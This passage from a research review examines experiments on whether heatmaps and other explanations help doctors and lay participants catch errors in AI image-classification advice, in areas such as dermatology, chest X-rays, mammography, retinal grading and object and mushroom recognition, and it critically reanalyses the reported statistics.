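Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four displays by randomly assigning each participant to one. All four showed the AI's prediction and confidence. One showed nothing more, and the other three added either a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images that shared the predicted diagnosis, or text written by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

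In one experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. The AI was right on about 9.5 of the 12. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction helped most when it came with no further explanation, so heatmaps did not improve overall accuracy any further.

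Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians were more likely than non-experts to recognise the AI's mistakes. Xu and colleagues likewise describe experienced physicians as resilient to wrong advice with written explanations. But wrong advice can do little damage to people who would rarely have found the diagnosis without it. If a physician is right 11.5% of the time unaided, wrong advice can lower that physician's accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points.

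The 623 non-experts had no medical training and had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. They got 69.7% right on their own, so their accuracy had much more room to fall. Each saw ten correct predictions and two wrong ones. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's advice.

| What lay participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
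| With Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Each row of the table shows a larger gain from correct advice and a larger loss from wrong advice than the row above, as would be expected if explanations mainly make people readier to agree with the AI. Heatmaps changed both figures by less than one point compared with the prediction alone, so they had little effect. Written explanations had a much larger effect, in the same direction as in the chest X-ray experiment. One supported a false alarm of melanoma with the statement that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", which was a fair description of an unusual but harmless mole.

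When the AI was wrong, doctors and lay people who saw its advice before giving their own answer did worse than those who answered first.

### Marked regions against similar X-rays

The third chest X-ray experiment, by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues, compared explanations that marked regions of the image with explanations that showed similar past cases. The Radiological Society of North America summarises it in a statement, *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024). The 220 participants practised in the United States; 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training, and the median time in practice was three years.

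Each physician diagnosed eight patients from a short history and a chest X-ray. They looked at the X-ray alone for as long as they wanted and then saw advice from an assistant called ChestAId, which they could accept, edit or reject. One group saw the suspicious region marked with a box, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's own. No group received the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can rank the two kinds of explanation but cannot show whether either is better than none.

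Radiologists wrote the advice attributed to ChestAId, a fictional AI system, and others drew the boxes and picked the comparison images. Every case had one correct and one wrong suggestion, and each physician received the correct one for six randomly chosen cases and the wrong one for the other two. For example, some physicians read that a patient had a dislocated joint at the collarbone, which was correct, while others read that the same patient had a thickened patch on the lining of the lung.

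| | Marked region | Similar X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct advice | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Right diagnosis, wrong advice | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |
| Time on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Because the same X-rays came with both correct and wrong advice, the drop in accuracy from the first row to the second shows the effect of wrong advice. Accuracy fell by 69 points with marked regions and by 59 points with similar X-rays, and it depended far more on whether the advice was correct than on how the assistant explained it.

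When the advice was correct, physicians did better with marked regions in seven of the eight cases. The largest gains were on a rib fracture (64% with marks, 46% without) and a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest (97% with marks, 80% without). A mark should help with a rib fracture because the fracture is easy to overlook but fairly easy to confirm once someone points to it.

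When the advice was wrong, marking regions lowered accuracy in four cases and raised it in the other four. Overall, accuracy was 2.5 points lower with marked regions, but this could easily be chance. A rough 95% interval, which treats all the judgments as independent, runs from 11 points lower to 6 points higher. One of the larger differences came from the only healthy patient, for whom the wrong advice reported pneumonia. When a box marked the supposed pneumonia, 6 of 28 physicians rejected the advice and gave the right answer, compared with 11 of 28 who saw a similar X-ray without a box. This would fit the suspicion that a mark on healthy tissue makes a false alarm more persuasive, but the numbers are very small.

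Because physicians could type in any diagnosis, their accuracy on wrong advice also understates how often they overruled the assistant.

### Trust measured by speed

Prinster and colleagues also measured "simple trust", defined as how far a physician's final diagnosis agreed with the advice, divided by the time spent considering it. Physicians who agree quickly score high, and those who quickly reject the advice score strongly negative. Marked regions raised this score whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret it as reliance without verification. Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, warns in the RSNA statement that relying too much on the computer is a problem because AI is not always right.

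The score is weaker evidence for that warning than it seems. On wrong advice, physicians who saw regions marked with boxes were right about as often as the others but took four seconds less. Much of the increase in "trust" could therefore come from speed alone. Looking at one marked spot takes less time than searching and comparing two whole X-rays, so a physician could check the advice just as carefully in less time. The result does show that physicians with boxes spent hardly any longer on wrong advice than on correct advice. If the boxes had made errors look suspicious, one would expect physicians to take longer over wrong advice.

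When the advice was correct, the benefit of marking regions with boxes also depended on the assistant's stated confidence, a random number between 65% and 94%. Physicians outside radiology did better when shown boxes than when shown similar X-rays only if the stated confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. The boxes were also tighter at high confidence, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of stated confidence from the effect of a tighter box.

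A box drawn by a radiologist is also a more generous test than a real heatmap, because it has a sharp edge and covers the abnormality more exactly than a stretched grid of 49 values. Senoner and colleagues argue that studies with expert annotations cannot show whether real explainable AI improves performance, and the point applies here. Drawn boxes may also make false diagnoses harder to reject, because a radiologist will presumably choose a spot that looks plausible, while a real network might highlight an irrelevant area such as a shoulder.

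*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compares explained advice with unexplained advice, which Prinster and colleagues did not do. Marks on the X-ray helped physicians who were not radiologists. But participants received only correct advice, so the results bear on the follow rate and not on overruling.

### Overruling in the three experiments

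The table shows how marked regions or heatmaps affected accuracy when the advice was wrong or came from a biased model. Positive numbers mean that people with heatmaps or boxes were more accurate than the comparison group.

| Experiment | Source of the bad advice | Compared with | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Models trained to be biased | Prediction only | +2.3 points (−2.7 to 7.2) |
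| Kayser and colleagues | A network's real false alarms | Written explanation | +6.2 points |
| Prinster and colleagues | Invented by radiologists | Similar X-ray | −2.5 points (roughly −11 to 6) |

The only clear difference is between heatmaps and text, and it probably arose more because the text was persuasive than because the heatmaps helped. It is therefore weak evidence that heatmaps protect people from AI errors. The Michigan comparison of heatmaps with the prediction alone is compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or slight harm. The lower overrule rate among the radiologists tested by Senoner and colleagues points the other way and is just as uncertain.

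The biased models' odd-looking patches gave heatmaps a better chance of helping than most real errors would. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, the heatmaps that misled people were the sensible-looking ones on false alarms. The two experiments where the type of error is known barely tested wrong all-clears. All the errors in one were false alarms, and in the other only one of ChestAId's eight wrong suggestions was "normal". That suggestion was for the patient with the hiatus hernia, and 10 of the 48 physicians who received it found the right diagnosis, five with each kind of explanation.

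## Studies in which the same clinicians read with and without heatmaps

Radiology researchers often test a new aid with a reader study, in which a small group of doctors reads the same images several times, once under each condition. A few readers may be enough to detect an effect, but if the conditions come in a fixed order, practice and memory favour the last one. For example, radiologists in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) read screening mammograms first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it.

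Researchers can separate the effect of heatmaps from that of practice by reversing the order for half the readers. Suppose heatmaps lower the rate at which people accept wrong advice by $h$ percentage points, and having done the task once before lowers it by $p$ points. For readers who get heatmaps in the second round, the rate with heatmaps is $h + p$ points lower than without. For readers who get heatmaps first, the practice benefits the round without them, so the difference is only $h - p$. If the two groups show differences of 18 and 6 points, heatmaps account for 12 points and practice for 6. When all readers get heatmaps last, only the 18 is visible, and recruiting more readers doesn't help. (The calculation assumes that seeing heatmaps doesn't change how people later read without them.)

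### Altered recommendations on mammograms

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, a reader study by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues published in 2026, reports one of the most favourable results for heatmaps. Between March and June 2024, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone, then with an AI's recommendation, and then with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap. At least a month separated the sessions, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

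The AI recommended a category on a scale resembling BI-RADS, which radiologists use to report how suspicious a breast looks. Neighbouring categories can lead to different care, since category 3 (probably benign) usually means a follow-up scan and category 4 (suspicious) usually means a biopsy. Without telling the radiologists, Pesapane and colleagues moved 30% of the recommendations by one category, enough to make them wrong but still plausible.

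In some readings, the radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding. The researchers call following a wrong recommendation in this situation automation bias, which is a form of overreliance. In the other readings, the radiologists answered before seeing the recommendation, and the researchers counted how often the radiologists then changed a correct answer towards the wrong advice, which is also overreliance.

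| When the radiologist saw the altered advice | Followed it without heatmap | Followed it with heatmap | Raw odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| After a first answer | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) | 0.41 | 0.61 |

Each cell of the table covers 180 readings, 30 per radiologist. The researchers moved 30% of the 200 recommendations, which gave 60 altered cases. Six radiologists read each of these once per session, for 360 readings split evenly between the two ways of showing the advice. Across both rows, the radiologists followed wrong advice 126 times without heatmaps and 63 times with them, half as often.

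The two radiologists at each of three levels of experience together made 60 readings in each condition. When the advice came first, the least experienced pair followed it in 25 readings without heatmaps and 12 with them, and the most experienced pair in 18 and about 10. AuntMinnieEurope reports p-values below 0.01 for the reductions at every level of experience. For the most experienced pair, an ordinary test comparing 18 with 10 gives a p-value of about 0.08, and a test that pairs the readings by case could get below 0.01 only if practically every change went in the same direction. With only two radiologists at each level, the differences between levels are also weak evidence.

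Answering first did little to protect the radiologists from wrong advice. They followed it 65 times when they saw it before answering and 61 times when they saw it afterward, and the second count includes only cases in which their first answer had been right. If their first answers were right 86% of the time, as they were on the unaltered cases without AI, they abandoned about 39% of their correct first answers without heatmaps and 20% with them. Pesapane and colleagues nevertheless suggest an initial unaided read as one way to make AI safer. Xu and colleagues' experiments on skin disease support that suggestion better than these figures do.

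### Why the adjusted effect is smaller

When the advice came first, radiologists without heatmaps followed wrong advice 65 times and did not follow it 115 times, which gives odds of 0.57. With heatmaps, they followed it 32 times and did not follow it 148 times, which gives odds of 0.22 and an odds ratio of 0.38. Pesapane and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71) from a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for some readers or cases being more prone to error than others.

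The gap between these numbers is odd. Starting from 36.1%, an odds ratio of 0.56 would lower the rate to about 24%, but the radiologists reached 17.8%. The same people read the same mammograms in both sessions, so there should be little imbalance to correct. Adjusting for differences between readers and cases also usually moves an odds ratio further from 1, but here the ratio moved closer to 1. The usual shift happens because averaging over easy and hard cases makes the effect look smaller than it is within each case.

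If the 360 readings were independent, the interval around the raw ratio would run from about 0.23 to 0.62. The adjusted interval is only half as wide on the logarithmic scale that such models use, and an interval that narrow would normally require about four times as many readings. Pairing by case might explain some of the narrowing. The researchers might also have fitted the model to a larger set of readings, in which heatmaps made less difference. Either way, "roughly half" describes the raw counts, and the model supports a smaller effect.

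### A third look at the same mammograms

The heatmaps came in the last of three sessions, so every reading with a heatmap was also a third reading. Few radiologists will remember a particular mammogram out of 200 after a month, but a radiologist who has twice judged a breast to be probably benign may reach that judgment more easily the third time, and so be less inclined to accept a recommendation one category higher. Such practice would reduce the errors that Pesapane and colleagues counted.

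The radiologists had also spent a whole session with an AI that gave altered advice on 60 cases. They didn't know about the alterations, but they could have noticed that the AI was often slightly wrong and become more sceptical. If so, they should also have followed correct recommendations less often. Their accuracy on the unaltered cases is some evidence against a large effect of this kind, since it was 90.1% with AI and heatmaps and 86.2% unaided. But the AI's recommendations alone may have produced the whole gain, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the heatmaps. A fair test would compare how often the radiologists followed correct recommendations with and without heatmaps, to determine whether they got better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones or just became less willing to agree with the AI.

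A comparison group that read twice with the AI and never saw a heatmap would have shown how far overreliance falls by itself.

The way the researchers created the AI's errors may also have made them easier to notice. AuntMinnieEurope describes changes to the recommendations but mentions none to the heatmaps. If the heatmaps were left unchanged, each altered recommendation appeared with a map explaining the original one. A radiologist might see "suspicious" next to a map with no convincing patch, or "probably benign" next to a bright, compact one. Real errors would not come with this mismatch, because the map reflects the same computation that produced the error. The mismatch may have been subtle, since a shift of one category is small and Grad-CAM maps for neighbouring categories could look much alike.

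The unaltered cases presumably included some of the AI's own mistakes, each with its matching heatmap. How often the radiologists overruled those mistakes would be a better guide to clinical use than the results from the 360 altered readings.

Pesapane and colleagues present their study as a controlled demonstration that bias can be reduced, not an estimate of how often it occurs. The study took place at one centre, half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a system in clinical use would be. They note that even with heatmaps, the radiologists followed nearly one in five wrong recommendations, and suggest that some misread the maps or relied on quick judgments under time pressure.

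### Retinal photographs, each read once

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can lead to blindness. They used a five-grade scale from no disease to proliferative disease, in which fragile new vessels grow. Each doctor saw each photograph only once, which avoided the memory problem. The doctors graded some photographs unassisted, some with a bar chart of the model's scores for the five grades, and the rest with both the scores and an integrated-gradients heatmap.

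*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) is an abstract that covers nine of these readers and a slightly different set of photographs. It reports that each doctor read each photograph in only one of the three conditions, so about three doctors graded each photograph in each condition. The same doctors read in all three conditions, as in a reader study, but none could remember a photograph from an earlier round.

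The scores alone did most of the work:

| | Unassisted | Scores only | Scores and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse disease detected | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Eyes without it correctly cleared | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |

Compared with scores only, heatmaps raised detection by 1.2 points and lowered correct clearances by 0.6 points. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so both differences could be chance. Even if both are real, the trade-off is not obviously good for screening. Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019) reports that 70% of the photographs showed no retinopathy. Among 1,000 such patients, at most 300 have moderate or worse disease, so heatmaps would lead to at most about 4 more detections. They would also add at least 4 false alarms among the 700 or more patients without moderate or worse disease.

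The benefit and the harm are easier to see on the full five-grade scale. Taly and colleagues found that, in eyes with disease, doctors chose the right grade for 47.5% of photographs unassisted, 56.9% with scores and 61.5% with scores and heatmaps. The model alone reached 57.5%. The margins of error were about 5.5 points, so the gain from adding heatmaps is uncertain. But the heatmaps seemed to help most in the cases one would expect, such as poor photographs and signs that doctors often miss. These signs include scars from laser treatment, which an eye doctor can probably recognise once a heatmap points to them.

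Sayres and colleagues found that graders were less accurate on eyes without disease when they saw scores and heatmaps (p = 0.006), apparently compared with grading unassisted. Müller describes this as overdiagnosis, with the heatmaps misleading experts into seeing problems in normal eyes. He concludes that only explanations of correct predictions helped.

However, splitting the results by disease does not show whether the doctors followed wrong advice. If the model wrongly detected disease and the heatmap made the error convincing, the doctors relied on the model too much. If the model correctly found no disease but the heatmap still put a coloured patch on the retina, a doctor may have mistaken the patch for a lesion and rejected a correct prediction, which would be underreliance. In the chest X-ray experiment by Senoner and colleagues, heatmaps seem to have had the opposite effect and reassured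 radiologists about healthy lungs.

The retina study also found strong practice effects. Heatmaps slowed the doctors down at first, but grading times fell during the experiment in every condition, and most sharply with heatmaps. A study that always put heatmaps last would have missed part of the initial slowdown.

The bar chart of scores could itself help doctors overrule the model. Sayres and Krause (2018), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, describe a photograph in which a panel of specialists found moderate disease. Two of the three doctors who graded it unassisted saw none. The model's highest score was also for "no disease", but it gave some weight to "moderate", and all three doctors who saw the scores without a heatmap chose the right grade. Google researchers picked this single example to illustrate their system, but it shows how a second-highest score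 can prompt another look and help people catch a missed finding without a heatmap.

### Help from heatmaps mixed with other help

In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022), four radiologists in Munich judged whether each of 200 suspicious breast lesions was benign or malignant. Biopsies had shown that 99 were malignant. The radiologists first read the images unaided, then saw a heatmap without the AI's prediction, and finally saw the prediction and its certainty as well. They could revise their answer after each step.

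The heatmap came from an occlusion method, which covers one part of the image at a time and measures how much the prediction changes. With the heatmap alone, the radiologists' accuracy went from 75.0% to 75.3% (p = 0.84). When they also saw the AI's prediction and certainty, it reached 77.8% (p = 0.045). The AI was slightly less accurate than the radiologists, at about 73%, so it presumably helped them because it made different mistakes.

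The figures for the heatmap alone are inconsistent. The reported overall accuracy is lower than both the 76.3% of malignant lesions and the 76.7% of benign ones correctly classified, which is impossible. Those two percentages would imply an overall accuracy of about 76.5%, a gain of 1.5 points instead of the reported 0.3. But Jungmann and colleagues also report that 55% of the changes radiologists made because of the heatmap alone were wrong, which should have lowered accuracy slightly. The safest reading seems to be that the heatmap alone had an effect close to zero on accuracy.

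This is a hard test for a heatmap because the researchers had cropped every image to the lesion, so the radiologists already knew where to look and needed to know what the lesion was. The heatmaps mostly coloured the border between the lesion and the surrounding tissue, whereas the radiologists looked for asymmetry and distortion. They found the display unintuitive at first, but three of the four still valued it as a check on the AI. Those three said that a certainty of 70% to 80% together with a plausible heatmap led them to revise their answers.

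It is unclear whether the heatmap contributed to those revisions. Nobody saw the prediction and certainty without the heatmap, so the later gain could have come entirely from the prediction and certainty. The radiologists also always saw the heatmap first, and could change their answers before they saw the prediction it was meant to explain. A heatmap is hard to interpret without knowing whether it supports "benign" or "malignant".

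The radiologists had also read all 200 lesions six weeks earlier, and each radiologist's two unaided readings often differed. Agreement beyond chance was between 0.31 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect. Because the numbers of benign and malignant lesions were nearly equal, this means that each radiologist gave the same answer both times on roughly 65% to 80% of lesions and changed about 40 to 70 answers without help. On average, a radiologist changed 21 answers in response to the AI. Jungmann and colleagues could attribute those 21 changes to the display because they recorded them within one session. In studies that compare sessions weeks apart, the effect of a heatmap is mixed with changes that would have happened anyway.

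Changes of mind also matter for the altered mammograms. When the radiologists saw the advice first, they might have given some of the answers counted as following it even without the advice. Their unaided answers on the same 60 cases would show how many.

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) report a test accuracy of 99% for a system developed with 30,020 images from 790 patients. They say that adding explanations and radiologists' feedback improved the results further, but this improvement can't be credited to the explanations because the radiologists also contributed their own knowledge. At 99% accuracy, the AI makes about one error per 100 images, so even with a proper prediction-only condition, three readers looking at 100 images each would have only about three chances in total to overrule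 a wrong prediction.

### Why wrong advice lost half its effect in one study

Pesapane and colleagues found a large benefit where most other experiments found little or none. In the randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians from biased models. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot in which all participants read the same 15 mammograms, is closer in subject to the Milan study. According to a summary in the newsletter Veterinary View Box, radiologists in the pilot tended to follow both correct and incorrect suggestions whatever explanations they received, including heatmaps.

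Specialist knowledge is one possible explanation. Breast radiologists know what a suspicious mass looks like and can judge a marked spot better than a hospital doctor who reads chest X-rays occasionally. But if knowledge made the heatmaps useful, we would expect the most experienced readers to benefit most, and in the Milan study the least experienced pair benefited at least as much as the most experienced. The participants in the 15-mammogram pilot were also radiologists.

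The type of error probably mattered more. Advice that is off by one category leaves the radiologist close to the right answer, who may not need to reject the AI's whole account of the image. However, small errors can still have a strong influence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists received suggested BI-RADS categories for 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right, but only 19.8% when they were wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The share of wrong advice was the same 30% as in Milan, yet its effect was apparently much stronger, so the setting in which people encounter errors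 can matter as much as any heatmap.

The direction of the error may also matter. Moving a cancer down a category could delay a biopsy, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that wrong all-clears from AI cut readers' median sensitivity from 71% to 39%. Halving the total would be less reassuring if heatmaps mainly helped the Milan radiologists reject upward shifts.

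The most likely reasons for the unusually large effect are the order of the sessions and the possible mismatch between the maps and the altered advice. Both would favour heatmaps in the study without helping a radiologist who faces a real AI error on a new patient. A repeat of the study could test both at once by having half the radiologists do the heatmap session first and by computing each map for the category shown on the screen.

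## Experiments with lay participants on photographs and text

The experiments with doctors included few people or few AI errors, and often both. Researchers can recruit hundreds of lay participants online and show them many more errors. This gives more precise estimates of how often people follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones, but these participants may not know what the marked region should look like.

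### Everyday objects and dog breeds

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to accept or reject a neural network's labels for photographs. Of these participants, 161 saw photographs from 1,000 classes, ranging from animals to cooking pots, and the other 159 saw only dogs, which the network sorted into 120 breeds. Before each photograph, everyone read a short definition of the label and saw three typical pictures of it.

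The network labeled a third of the photographs correctly and made genuine errors on another third. The rest were adversarial images, in which the researchers had changed the pixels slightly to make the network fail. Each participant judged 30 photographs without feedback.

Each task had five groups of at least 30 people, and each group saw a different display. The prediction-only group saw the label and the network's confidence. Two groups also saw a heatmap, made either with Grad-CAM or with extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the small areas of a picture that best support the label. A fourth group saw a heatmap from a separate program that marks the most prominent object without using the network. The fifth saw the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label.

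The table covers the unaltered photographs. The values of $d'$ (discrimination) and $c$ (more negative when people agree more readily) are calculated from the published rates.

| Photographs and display | Follow rate | Overrule rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, prediction only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 1.34 | −0.39 |
| Objects, Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 1.47 | −0.50 |
| Objects, extremal perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 1.37 | −0.42 |
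| Objects, prominent-object map | 83.8% | 60.4% | 1.25 | −0.36 |
| Objects, similar photographs | 89.3% | 63.3% | 1.58 | −0.45 |
| Dogs, prediction only | 75.1% | 41.7% | 0.47 | −0.44 |
| Dogs, Grad-CAM | 77.9% | 39.5% | 0.50 | −0.52 |
| Dogs, extremal perturbation | 79.0% | 32.5% | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| Dogs, prominent-object map | 71.2% | 46.2% | 0.46 | −0.33 |
| Dogs, similar photographs | 79.6% | 33.0% | 0.39 | −0.63 |

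Each rate is based on roughly 300 judgments, so two overrule rates less than about eight points apart could easily differ by chance. With Grad-CAM, people followed slightly more correct labels and overruled slightly fewer wrong ones in both tasks, but both changes are too small to be certain. The results are clearer for dogs, where extremal perturbation lowered the overrule rate by nine points and similar photographs lowered it by almost as much.

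The prominent-object map, which ignored the classifier, is a useful control, like Lai and Tan's random heatmap. On dog images, people who saw it told right labels from wrong ones about as well as people who saw Grad-CAM or no map, so any information Grad-CAM conveyed about the network's reasoning did not detectably help them catch its errors. People with the prominent-object map also rejected more labels than the others did, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of those maps.

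Summarising the same data as accuracy can make heatmaps look much better. The researchers had picked equal numbers of easy and hard photographs, so they also estimated how people would do with the usual mix, which is mostly easy ones. For everyday objects, estimated accuracy was 84.8% with the prediction only and 88.8% with the best heatmap. The improvement with Grad-CAM came almost entirely from easy photographs that the network had labelled correctly, where the follow rate rose from 92.2% to 98.0%. On easy photographs that it had labelled wrongly, the overrule rate went from 78.6% to 77.6%.

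On the dog photographs, a rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 50% reached an estimated accuracy of 81.1%, higher than people achieved with the confidence score alone or with any of the heatmaps.

### Why a marked region can persuade without informing

With the same network and heatmap methods, the overrule rate was about 60% for objects and about 40% for dogs. Most people know what a cooking pot looks like, but few know what separates a Gordon setter from a mountain dog. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the heatmaps tended to mark a broad part of the dog's body rather than the feature that identifies the breed. A viewer who doesn't know that feature can confirm only that the highlighted area is on the dog. Chen and colleagues' alien, who sees the word "basketball" highlighted but can't read it, is in the same position.

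Signal detection theory helps explain why a heatmap patch on the dog would increase agreement with the AI's breed label. The patch may make any label look a little more credible, right or wrong. People then accept more correct labels and more wrong ones, while $d'$, which measures how well they tell the two apart, stays the same.

The Grad-CAM result for dogs is close to what this account predicts. If discrimination had stayed at its prediction-only level while the follow rate rose to 77.9%, the overrule rate would have fallen to 38.3%. The observed rate was 39.5%.

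Lack of knowledge may not be the whole explanation, though. Before each photograph, participants reported whether they knew the class. In the Grad-CAM group, accuracy on dogs was 60.8% for breeds they said they knew and 60.3% for the others. This is a weak test of whether knowledge helps, because someone can know of a breed without being able to tell it from a similar one. It does suggest that people are poor judges of whether they can tell similar breeds apart.

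Heatmaps seem least helpful when the network is both wrong and confident. When the network mislabelled dogs with at least 80% confidence, people overruled 25.9% of the labels if they saw only the prediction, 19.6% if they also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and 15.2% if they also saw an extremal perturbation heatmap. Each group made only about 100 of these judgments, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. But a heatmap that helped people spot these errors would be especially valuable, because they can't detect them from the confidence score.

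The two tasks show a similar contrast on adversarial images. The overrule rates in this table are calculated from the published averages, assuming that adversarial images made up a third of each group's judgments.

| Display | Objects | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 71% | 68% |
| Grad-CAM | 70% | 65% |
| Extremal perturbation | 75% | 59% |
| Similar photographs | 75% | 58% |

For objects, similar photographs could help people spot an error. In one adversarial picture, the network had labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, but the real lorikeets shown beside it had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. For dogs, the similar photographs often showed a breed almost identical to the right one, which made the wrong label look more plausible.

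Knowing how heatmaps work does not obviously help either. In a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers on everyday objects, the five who used Grad-CAM got 68.0% right and the six who used similar photographs got 76.7%. There was no comparison group without an explanation, and the groups were too small to show much more than that Grad-CAM was not the better aid for these researchers, despite their expertise in AI.

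### Judging a prediction from the map alone

Participants who can see the name of the predicted class may ignore the heatmap and rely on what they know about the object. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) prevented this by hiding the name. Participants saw a photograph and a heatmap and had to judge from the heatmap whether the prediction was right. The full project consisted of 19 studies with 50 online workers each, and some of those studies tested explanations other than heatmaps.

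The two heatmap methods were Grad-CAM and BagNet. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence for each class from small regions of the image and predicts the class with the largest total. Its heatmap shows exactly this evidence, so it necessarily reflects the prediction.

| Photographs and heatmap | Believed when correct (follow rate) | Believed when wrong | Overrule rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 32.8% |
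| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 42.4% |
| Objects, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 44.8% |
| Objects, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 35.6% |

In every row, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. They were poor at telling correct predictions from wrong ones, with $d'$ ranging from 0.04 for objects with BagNet to 0.50 for birds with BagNet. Lay people who saw a map that faithfully shows the evidence for a prediction therefore could not reliably tell whether the prediction was correct.

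Kim and colleagues interpret the results as confirmation bias, meaning that people who see an explanation tend to believe the prediction. The experiment can't establish that the heatmaps caused this belief, because it had no prediction-only condition. There was none because a photograph with neither a label nor a map would have given participants nothing to judge. People who are guessing may also say "correct" more often than "wrong". The low discrimination is more informative, because a general habit of saying "correct" would not explain it.

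In a second task, participants saw heatmaps for four possible classes at once and chose the class they thought was right. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network's top prediction was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Participants probably did better when the network was right because the class it scores highest tends to have the most convincing map.

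Participants still valued the explanations. They said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it for a low-risk use, such as identifying birds for educational purposes. For a high-risk use, such as interpreting scenes for a self-driving car, it would have to be 10.9 points more accurate.

Some of the "errors" in such experiments are debatable, because a photograph can contain several objects but have only one accepted label. In *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), people rated how correct a network's classifications were. The network classified one image labelled "pot pie" as "lemon". Participants rated this prediction as more correct when the explanation highlighted the pulp of a lemon, apparently because they could see what the prediction referred to.

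Across the four ambiguous pictures in one set, the average agreement rating rose from 2.83 with example images alone to 3.04 when the examples had marked parts. This result is tentative because the researchers picked out the ambiguous pictures after seeing the ratings and used a one-sided test (p = 0.036). Agreeing more also may not have been a mistake if the picture did contain a lemon.

### Picking mushrooms with an app

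Some of the more encouraging results with lay people come from studies of mushroom picking by researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz. In the first, *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues gave 410 online participants a fictitious app called Forestly. Participants imagined gathering mushrooms for a stew. For each photograph, they judged whether the mushroom was edible and decided whether to pick it.

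The app listed the most likely species, with the probability of each and whether it was edible. Half of the participants also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and, for each listed species, the most similar photograph from the AI's collection. These participants made significantly more correct decisions than those who saw only the predictions, and their trust in the app better matched whether it was right. A short lesson on how the AI worked made no difference.

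The second study, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023), moved the task to an artificial forest at an arts festival. It analysed the decisions of 328 visitors, who searched for model mushrooms and scanned them with a tablet. As before, visitors who were given explanations did better at judging whether mushrooms were edible and at deciding which ones to pick. This time the explanations did not significantly affect trust.

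Everyone who saw a heatmap also saw the similar photographs, so the better decisions cannot be credited to the heatmaps. The main result in both studies is the number of correct decisions, not separate rates for following correct predictions and overruling wrong ones. The selection of mushrooms is another reason for caution. According to JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the team searched through hundreds of photographs, predictions and explanations by hand to find the best set. The festival study used only ten mushrooms, so it offers better evidence that the effect holds for other people than for other AI errors.

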